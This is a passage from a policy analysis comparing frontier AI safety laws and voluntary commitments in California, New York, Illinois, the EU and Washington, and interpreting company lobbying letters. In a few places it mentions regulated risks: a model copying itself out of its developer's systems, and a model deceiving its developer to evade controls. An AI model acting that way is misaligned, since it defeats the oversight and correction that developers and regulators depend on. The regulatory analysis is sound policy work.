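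SB 53 requires a company to describe its own security practices and follow them. Under the Code, the company must at least be able to stop insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat.

The Code and the state laws also cover slightly different dangers. Only the Code includes harmful manipulation. The state laws include serious crimes that a model commits by itself, such as extortion and theft, which the Code does not list as a separate category. California also requires companies to summarize, normally every three months, any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their models.

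A company that follows the Code fully has therefore done most of the work that SB 53 requires, so the difference in compliance cost (ΔC) in the earlier model is small. The company would still have to prepare separate documents for each regulator, and California gives no formal credit for following the Code. All three states let a company satisfy at least the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, but none recognises a European one. Illinois offers the broadest credit, but only if the federal rule also requires an equivalent audit.

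One reason to be careful about calling the Code stricter is that several of its duties apply only "as appropriate" or where necessary, and a signatory may expect the AI Office to interpret them leniently. By contrast, anyone can check whether a company has posted its framework on its website.

### What counts as an incident

The gap between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline is narrower in practice than it looks in the table, because all three states require a company to alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws' definitions of an incident matter more than their deadlines.

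California, New York and Illinois require a company to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

The FRONTIER Act would require a company to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone had been hurt. SB 1047 would also have covered the theft, because it defined an incident as an event of certain kinds that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the bill's deadline as 72 hours. So for stolen weights, the state law with the longest deadline and the two with the shortest lead to the same result, and the European rule is stricter than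 all of them.

The state laws require companies to report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured. It occurs when a model deceives the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) imposed duties on companies before they began to train a model. A company had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative the company controlled. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from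 a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if such a risk remained.

California's attorney general could have sued over a violation that caused harm or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A company could therefore have faced a penalty before anyone was hurt, and the court would have had to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

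SB 53 also lets the attorney general act before any harm occurs, for example over a misleading statement about risk, but not over the quality of the company's precautions. Suppose a company's tests find that a new model can give substantial help to someone making a nerve agent, and its framework allows release with a warning label. If the company adds the label, publishes an accurate summary of the tests and releases the model, it has probably complied with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the release itself could have been unlawful. This difference is the main reason it is fair to call SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", as an analysis for the California Legislature did.

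The EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act come closer to SB 1047 here than the three state laws do. The EU act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. After a formal finding, the Secretary could issue a renewable 90-day order. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

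The bill would also create a system of licensed verifiers for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. At least every six months, a verifier would report on whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This review goes well beyond the procedural audit in Illinois.

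SB 1047 also covered more businesses. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. Its main test for developers was whether a model had used more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, with no revenue threshold. A new company with several hundred million dollars of investment and no sales would have had every duty in the bill. Under SB 53, the same company would not need a framework until its annual revenue passed $500 million. It would still have to publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the clause on fines applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois also limit their main penalties to large developers.

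### Fines and lawsuits

Fines under the EU AI Act can be far larger than those in the state laws. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to 3 per cent of that, or $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same sum. SB 1047 based its fines on the cost of computing power. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, they could reach $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. In California, the same delay would cost the company at most $1 million if the state treated it as a single violation.

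A company that signed the Code and opposed SB 53 is therefore unlikely to have opposed the bill because California's fines were larger. However, signing does not expose a company to the European fines, since the AI Act applies to it whether or not it signs. Signing may even reduce the chance of a fine by giving the company an agreed way to comply.

New York and Illinois explicitly bar private lawsuits over violations. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, but a worker who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue and recover legal fees. All three laws leave existing remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

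SB 1047 was different because it let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, for harm, so a liability objection to it would have had a clear basis in the text. The same objection to SB 53 would have to rest on the fines, or on the chance that plaintiffs would use a company's published framework against it in court. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers, but not developers, from most lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred.

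Voluntary testing creates none of these risks. CAISI and Britain's institute cannot fine a company or stop a release, and a company can stop cooperating. A participating company provides staff time and some access to its models, and it may learn of a danger that it would be embarrassed to ignore, but it has no legal duty to act on the results.

### The pairs, from closest to most distant

The ranking below depends on how many duties two rules share and whether their remaining differences alone could explain why a company would accept one and oppose the other.

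1. **SB 53 and the final RAISE Act** are the closest pair and can serve as a matched pair. The definitions and the framework topics are nearly identical, and the differences in deadlines, filings and rulemaking are modest. Because both are state laws, the pair cannot show whether a company objects to states as such. It is better suited to testing how a company reacts to a second similar law, provided its statement about RAISE concerns the amended text.

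2. **SB 53 and SB 315** are almost as close apart from the audit. They are useful mainly when a company accepts the stricter law after resisting the milder one, because stricter duties cannot explain that change. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 in the Illinois legislature.

3. **SB 53 and the Code** can also serve as a matched pair, with more care. They share the framework, the model reports and the incident reports. The Code demands more testing and SB 53 demands more publication. A signatory's opposition to SB 53 therefore can't be put down to a heavier workload in general, though it could reflect the publication duty or the nuisance of a second set of documents. This is the only one of the three closest pairs that compares two different kinds of lawmaker.

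4. **SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act** match closely in part. The federal bill's audit clause repeats much of the wording in the Illinois law, and both have a 72-hour deadline and a similar model report. For a developer large enough to need a licensed verifier, however, the federal bill is far stricter, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its models. The bill would also displace the state laws, which gives companies a separate reason to support it. A company that backs both has accepted outside audits, but its support for the federal bill reveals little about whether it objects to the venue.

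5. **SB 1047 and the Code** are a poor match. Both include testing before release and a judgement about acceptable risk, but the Code has no requirement for a shutdown capability and no provision for damages. The Code also followed SB 1047 by almost a year, and it explains how to comply with a law that already applied. A company that opposed the first and signed the second could have done so for any of the four reasons. SB 1047 and SB 53 are no better as a matched pair, because the second bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the audit, the ban on risky releases and the claims for damages together. If a company opposed the first bill and accepted the second, its change of position can't show which of these mattered to it.

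6. **SB 1047 and British testing** cannot serve as a matched pair. A company that lets the AI Security Institute test its models keeps the right to release them whatever the result. SB 1047 could have made the release illegal and the company liable for the consequences. Even a company that opposed all binding safety rules could accept the British arrangement, so its cooperation says almost nothing about why it opposed the Californian bill.

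## Signing the EU Code of Practice and agreeing to government testing

The Code of Practice and SB 53 are the only one of the closest pairs of rules to come from different kinds of lawmaker, so it matters how much a company's signature on the Code can prove. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and asked companies to sign before the AI Act's duties began on 2 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign, according to *AI Act*, a note by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

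Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories at the start. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI. The Commission does not explain the difference, but none of the large American developers joined or left. Most of the other signatories are smaller firms, and the safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls a systemic risk.

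The next table compares the Code with two other voluntary commitments: a testing agreement with CAISI and the accord that company heads signed with President Trump.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | CAISI testing agreement by May 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three chapters | Yes | Signed |
| Anthropic | All three chapters | Yes | Signed |
| Google | All three chapters | Yes | Signed |
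| Microsoft | All three chapters | Yes | Not a signatory |
| Amazon | All three chapters | None announced | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | None | None announced | Signed |

### What signing the Code does

The AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not it signs the Code. The European Commission describes the Code as guidance that creates no new duties, so a company that signs is choosing how to show that it obeys the law.

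A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office will focus on checking that the company follows the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's, so a company that rejects the Code may have to work through it anyway. Companies that don't sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then loses this easier way of showing compliance in the areas the other chapters cover.

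Signing had other attractions in 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, and they belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

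Signing the Code did not mean that a company endorsed the AI Act, just as taking the standard deduction on a tax return does not mean endorsing the income tax. A company that declined to sign still had to comply with the Act and would have a harder time proving that it did. Even a company that thought the Act should never have passed would therefore have signed if the Code was the easier way to obey it.

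A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company approves of the rules. It is better evidence that the company expected to be able to follow them, since signing a code it could not follow would have caused it problems after the first year.

Google agreed to sign the Code despite several objections. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text was better than the first drafts, which companies had lobbied to change, but it remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe. It was specifically concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

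All three of Google's complaints are about the Code's content, and only the one about trade secrets also applies to the American state laws. SB 53 has no copyright duties and doesn't require official approval before a model is released. Trade secrets could be a larger worry in California, where companies must publish their documents, although the law lets them redact these secrets.

### The argument that signatures prove RAISE feasible

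On 21 August 2025, while New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, its sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, responded to claims that the bill was bad for business or that the most advanced developers could not comply with it. They said in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) that the decision of Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to sign the Code "makes clear that was always a lie".

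This is a good argument against the claim that compliance is impossible. The Code's safety chapter covers the same main duties as RAISE, so a company that promises the EU it will carry them out can't easily tell New York that it lacks the staff or technical knowledge.

The argument still has some gaps. The sponsors wrote of "dozens of major developers", but most of the 26 signatories were not major developers, and the safety chapter applied to only a handful of them. The signatures were also less than a month old and came with a year of leniency, so they showed only that companies expected to be able to comply. And the bill still banned risky releases. The Code calls for a similar judgement about remaining risks, but a company might expect more room for discussion with the AI Office than in a New York court.

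The signatures show that a company can afford to do the work once, but not that doing it again in a different format for a different office is cheap. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had drawn a different conclusion from the same fact and asked California to accept adherence to the Code in place of separate compliance. Gounardes and Bores could fairly reply that the second set of documents costs much less than the first, and the overlap between the texts suggests that they would be right. But that argument needs an estimate of the extra work, and neither side supplied one.

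The argument doesn't apply to the other three objections. A company can follow the Code and still oppose New York's bill because it thinks Congress should regulate frontier models, expects 49 more state bills to follow, or worries about being sued by New York's attorney general. OpenAI's signature gave the sponsors a reply to only one kind of complaint.

If the largest developers already do most of this work for Europe, the bill adds less safety than it would have without the Code, which is awkward for its sponsors. It would still add publication, a local enforcer and a guarantee that the duties would survive if Europe relaxed its own. Those are good reasons to pass it, but a company whose objection is about venue or liability would oppose those same features.

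### Meta and xAI

Refusing to sign is more informative than signing. A company that refused took on extra work, more questions from the regulator and some bad publicity, so it presumably had a reason that mattered to it.

xAI's choice comes close to a controlled comparison. It accepted one chapter of the Code and rejected two, and all three had the same regulator, the same date and the same law behind them. Objections to the venue can't explain the difference, because Brussels wrote the whole Code. The difference has to come from the chapters themselves. In its announcement, xAI backed the safety chapter, called the copyright provisions an over-reach and described other parts as harmful to innovation. The copyright chapter asks companies to respect the wishes of rights holders who do not want their work used for training, and to set up a way for them to complain.

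This could be an objection to the burden of compliance, since excluding protected material takes work and may make a model worse. It could also be an objection to liability, because a company that documents its training data may help rights holders sue it. The choice of which chapters to sign doesn't distinguish between these objections.

xAI has behaved in a similar way in California. Musk publicly endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, although the bill was much stricter than anything the state has since enacted. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. So xAI's objections seem to follow the subject of a rule more than the government that made it. Musk's endorsement is the weakest part of this pattern, because it was a personal post on social media that committed xAI to nothing, and it came while larger rivals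 were fighting the bill.

Meta's case is harder to interpret. It refused to sign the Code but called SB 53 a step in the right direction, while the usual pattern is to accept Europe's rules and resist California's. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission says the Code does not exceed the Act's scope.

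Copyright could be part of the explanation but is unlikely to be all of it, because Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. The safety chapter also requires more than SB 53, especially on outside evaluation, so an ordinary objection to cost would explain Meta's pattern of positions. So would an objection to precedent, if Meta feared that regulators would interpret the Act according to a voluntary code that went further than the Act itself.

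General hostility to EU rules explains Meta's position less well. In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign a second European code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe, explained that the code matched labelling work Meta had been doing since February 2024, but also warned about regulatory complexity. Meta's willingness to sign this code after refusing one that required more than it already did is consistent with a concern about cost.

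None of this explains much about why companies resist American frontier bills. The duties that xAI singled out, on copyright and training data, do not appear in SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. The two cases do show that the EU's acceptance of a rule doesn't mean a company has accepted it, and that a company may dislike one part of a rule for reasons unrelated to the rest. A legislator who hears a broad complaint about a bill can ask which clause the company would remove first.

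### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their first testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* read this as a criticism of the bill. The post sounds like an objection only to regulation by states, but the bill carried penalties and the agreement did not, so the two differed in more than the level of government.

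The agreements do involve real cooperation. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. A company that does this is evidently willing to let officials examine its most sensitive products, at least if the results stay private. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out that the centre has no permanent basis in law, and neither do the agreements.

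Britain's agreements with AI companies combine testing with business. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which is "voluntary, not legally binding", covers the use of OpenAI's models in public services, possible sites for data centres, and closer work with the AI Security Institute. In a similar memorandum, Google DeepMind says it will work more closely with the institute and give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft followed with a research agreement in May 2026. A company that hopes to sell to a government or build in its country has commercial reasons to cooperate that a state safety bill does not offer.

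In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official explained that the developers were "American companies". The institute's director acknowledged in a letter that it had no access to the model. Britain could do little more once the company stopped cooperating, and no fines or courts were involved.

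The White House dropped its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited on 12 October in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

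If a British statute had required the access, a request from Washington would not by itself have excused Anthropic. The episode also makes it harder to infer a company's preferences from its cooperation, because here Anthropic did what its own government wanted.

The same problem affects the American review scheme of August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to a framework that lets them submit a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. During that time, even the developer's own staff may have limited access to the model. SB 53 contains no waiting period, so the companies accepted a possible delay from Washington that California had not asked for.

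The companies may have agreed to voluntary reviews even though delay bothers them. The White House had recently considered making such reviews compulsory, so they may have seen the voluntary version as the milder of two likely outcomes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies gave up by joining, or how free they are to leave.

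### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is public and short. The chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, as did Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and, for xAI, Elon Musk. They committed their companies to four steps:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems they were not meant to enter.
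2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since California's law requires no outside audit. But its four steps include no duty to publish anything or to report incidents to the government. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* noted that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles.

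If a signatory breaks its promise, then, it faces embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. This is why a company's signature on the accord can't be set against its opposition to a state law, even where the two ask for the same thing. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a set of safety steps costs a company 5 points in an ordinary year but 50 points in a year when a rival is about to release a better model and delay is expensive. One year in ten is of the expensive kind. If a law requires the steps and the company obeys it, the average yearly cost is:

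0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5

If the steps are voluntary, the company can abandon them in the expensive year and accept, say, 10 points of embarrassment:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5

A company willing to bear 7 points would sign the promise and oppose the law simply because the freedom to stop is worth 4 points to it. This would be true even if the wording were identical, the company did not object to states as regulators, and the law carried no risk of lawsuits.

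The accord may also affect which laws pass. A company could sign to show that legislation is unnecessary, or because it wants legislation and the accord leaves room for it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Amodei, who has called for government guardrails, and Trump, who prefers self-policing, both signed it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act already contains many of the same principles, so companies will soon have to say whether they would accept them as law.

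The accord could still provide useful evidence on whether annual audits are practical. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the signatories agreed to when they met administration officials on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Board committees "will aim" to review compliance by then. A company that has hired an auditor and paid for a first review will find it hard to argue that an annual audit, like the one Illinois requires from 2028, is impractical. It could still object to having to publish the findings, or to a state being able to fine it for not having an audit.

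## Company letters on California's two safety bills

Companies sign codes and accords without giving reasons, but their letters to lawmakers usually give several. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, and OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom a year later, while the legislature was considering SB 53. These letters show which arguments each company was willing to make under its own name, but they are weaker evidence of which argument decided its position.

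### OpenAI's letter on SB 1047

In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to Senator Wiener dated 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill ten days before the legislature's deadline to pass it. He supported the goal of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them.

The next table sorts Kwon's arguments by the four objections. Its last column shows whether each argument would still apply if Congress passed the same text. If it would not, the argument is about who makes the rule, not what the rule requires.

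| Kwon's argument | Objection it fits | Would it apply to the same text passed by Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies have the expertise to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Venue | No |
| States would compete with the federal government for scarce experts | Venue | No |
| California's attorney general and a state board would oversee compliance | Venue | No |
| Federal policies would help the country compete with China and lead on global standards | Venue | No |
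| Rules on open models affect export controls and investment, which are federal matters | Venue | No |
| State laws would form a patchwork | Cost, precedent or venue | No |
| Companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep models out of California, and engineers would leave | Cost or liability | Only in part, since companies could still withhold models |
| The bill would slow innovation | Cost or liability | Yes |

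Only the last argument would still fully apply, and Kwon did not explain which duty would slow innovation. He mentioned the bill's safety protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models, but objected only to a state running them. He did not discuss the bill's shutdown requirement, yearly audits or ban on risky releases.

Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was fair, but he overstated OpenAI's position when he added that it had acknowledged the core provisions to be "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had supported only "the intent behind some of its provisions". Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter but did not expect it to. He said California would never have passed its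 data privacy law if it had followed OpenAI's reasoning.

Kwon's warning that companies would leave came from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), supports the warning with Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. That decision shows that a company may withhold a product when it dislikes a rule, but it doesn't show that it matters whether a state or a national government wrote the rule.

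### The federal bills OpenAI preferred

Kwon wrote that members of Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI backed. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers. He described no requirement for developers to test models, write safety plans or pay fines.

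He also praised the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House and President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, so OpenAI was not asking to be free of all duties. But The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* noted that the Republican Party had promised in its platform that summer to repeal the order.

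A company that accepted SB 1047's duties and objected only to a state imposing them could have asked Congress to adopt the same duties. Kwon did not, and if the California bill failed, OpenAI could expect little new regulation for some time. Leaving the matter to Congress would therefore also have spared OpenAI the bill's costs and liability, so it could have opposed the bill for either reason while arguing that Congress should decide.

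Some evidence suggests that the venue objection was sincere. Kwon accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring, so he did not oppose all state AI laws. The Nation (2024) reported that OpenAI had also made the national security argument to Wiener before it sent the letter. This evidence is limited, though, because both messages went to the same senator, and laws on hiring and deepfakes would mostly burden employers and people who misuse AI.

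### Meta, Google and Microsoft on the same bill

Meta objected to what the bill required. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a letter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" because there were no benchmarks for the safety tests it called for. Sherman also said that it put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", meaning companies that let anyone download and modify their models, as Meta did with Llama. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) summarises his third complaint, that developers would be liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, which would discourage them from releasing open models.

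The bill's text at the time partly supports him. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the bill required developers to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but did not name the tests. The committee's staff answered that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and the procedures developers already claimed to follow. Both sides could be right, since a company may test by its own standards and still not know whether a court would find those tests good enough.

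The complaint about open models has a firmer basis. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable safeguards for "derivatives" of its model, including copies that someone else had trained further using up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 per cent of the bill's threshold. Meta could therefore have duties for a version it had never seen, if someone downloaded a Llama model large enough to fall under the bill and trained it further within that limit.

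OpenAI kept its most advanced models on its own computers, where it could monitor them and switch them off. The clause would have been much harder on Meta, which may be one reason Sherman dwelt on it and Kwon did not.

Sherman still overstated the danger. The bill required reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones, and the attorney general could seek the main remedies only after harm occurred or when a threat was imminent. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", which was true, but he did not address how much riskier the bill might make releasing an open model.

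Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Wiener's mid-August amendments removed a perjury penalty, dropped a planned state agency and changed the legal standard for developers. Shortly before, Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix". His comment suggests that Meta objected to the central idea of making developers answer for what others do with their models, which small amendments could not remove. It could also mean that Meta preferred stopping the bill to negotiating over it.

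In a broader letter, Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. Google was complaining about how strict the bill was compared with rules elsewhere, which fits an objection to cost or liability better than an objection to state regulation in principle. A company that objected in principle would have had little reason to make that comparison.

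Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a committee analysis listed Google's registered position as "oppose unless amended" and Meta as having "concerns", while IBM was fully opposed. Meta's label was milder than Google's even though Meta was the company that found the bill hard to fix, so the labels are a poor guide to how strongly a company objected.

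Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, according to The Markup, and one of its lobbyists told The Nation that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. That preference is a mild form of the venue objection, and it doesn't show what, if anything, Microsoft disliked in the bill.

### Arguments that companies leave out

Opponents of SB 1047 often argued on behalf of others. Sherman wrote about small businesses and start-ups, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. His concern for start-ups was reasonable, because they build on free models that larger companies release. But the argument also let Meta avoid dwelling on its own risk of being sued.

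The companies said very little about the bill's protection for whistleblowers. The Markup found this striking, since their letters were long and current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had publicly asked for such protection that June. The companies may not have minded the clause, or they may have objected to it but seen no way to say so without looking bad. Trade associations criticised the whistleblower rules in SB 53 a year later, which makes the second explanation a little more likely.

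A company could find it equally hard to admit that it fears having to pay damages. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that cosponsored SB 1047, told The Markup that the companies were worried about liability, which Gandhi called "alien to tech." Meta openly said much the same. OpenAI's letter doesn't show whether Gandhi was right, because a company that feared paying for a catastrophe would probably rather talk to legislators about national security.

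Kwon's letter is almost wholly about venue, and we can use guessed probabilities to estimate how much that should change a reader's view of the company's main objection. Suppose a company that mainly objects to venue has a 90 per cent chance of writing such a letter, compared with 60 per cent for a company mainly worried about precedent, 50 per cent for liability and 40 per cent for cost. A reader who began with 25 per cent on each objection would end with about 38 per cent on venue, 25 on precedent, 21 on liability and 17 on cost. Venue becomes the most likely main objection, but the main objection is still probably one of the other three.

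Meta's letter is more hostile than Kwon's but more useful to a legislator, because Sherman named clauses that the legislature could change. Anthropic went further that July and proposed specific amendments. The legislature could have met Kwon's main argument only by withdrawing SB 1047.

### OpenAI's proposal to Governor Newsom

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but he rejected Kwon's main argument in his veto message (reprinted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

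When Lehane wrote to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI no longer asked California to leave frontier safety to Washington. Lehane instead invited the state to lead the way in aligning state rules with global standards. The Senate had just rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, so Congress was unlikely to stop the states soon. OpenAI may have changed its mind about state regulation, or it may have chosen an argument that Newsom might accept after rejecting its earlier one.

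Under the proposal, a form of deemed compliance, a developer would satisfy all of the state's requirements by signing the EU Code or making a safety agreement with an agency such as CAISI. It would not have to show that it was following what it had signed.

OpenAI had already committed to both steps, so under the proposal it would have complied with a California law without doing anything new.

The Code half of the proposal fits a cost objection well. The Code's main duties overlap with SB 53's, so accepting one set in place of the other would remove duplicate work. But by OpenAI's own account, that cost looks small for OpenAI. In the post that accompanied the letter, it argued for exempting start-ups because "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". It may have meant only that large firms would survive the expense, not that they wouldn't mind it. Still, a company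 whose main complaint was its own compliance costs would be unlikely to volunteer that large firms can absorb them.

The testing half of the proposal does not fit a concern about duplication, because a CAISI agreement does not require a company to publish a framework, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. California would have dropped those duties for any company that had agreed to be tested.

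Lehane could have made a narrower request, that California accept the same document a company sends to the European AI Office, provided the company published it and the attorney general could enforce it. That would have spared companies the extra drafting and kept the state's powers. SB 53 already allows something similar on a small scale, since a company can include its transparency report in the technical document it publishes with a new model. The bill also gives credit for federal incident-reporting rules only if they are equivalent to the state's or stricter, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Lehane's proposal had no such condition. Negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get, so the difference between his request and the narrower one is suggestive but not conclusive.

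An objection to venue, meaning which government makes and enforces the rules, explains the proposal better. Under the Code route, officials in Brussels would have judged whether a company was keeping its promises, and under the testing route nobody could have penalised it. California's attorney general would have had nothing to enforce under either route. However, a company that objected only to venue would not want any state to legislate, and Lehane hoped that California would create "a national model for states to follow".

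That phrase fits a precedent objection at least as well. If other states copied the clause, a company could satisfy every state frontier law with one signature, and later state laws could add duties that would not apply to OpenAI. Lehane's comparison with the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build, also concerns how a law might grow. Of the four objections, liability has the least support in the letter. Lehane mentioned it only as a danger to smaller developers, though the proposal would also have removed OpenAI's exposure to state fines.

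### Harmonising or replacing state law

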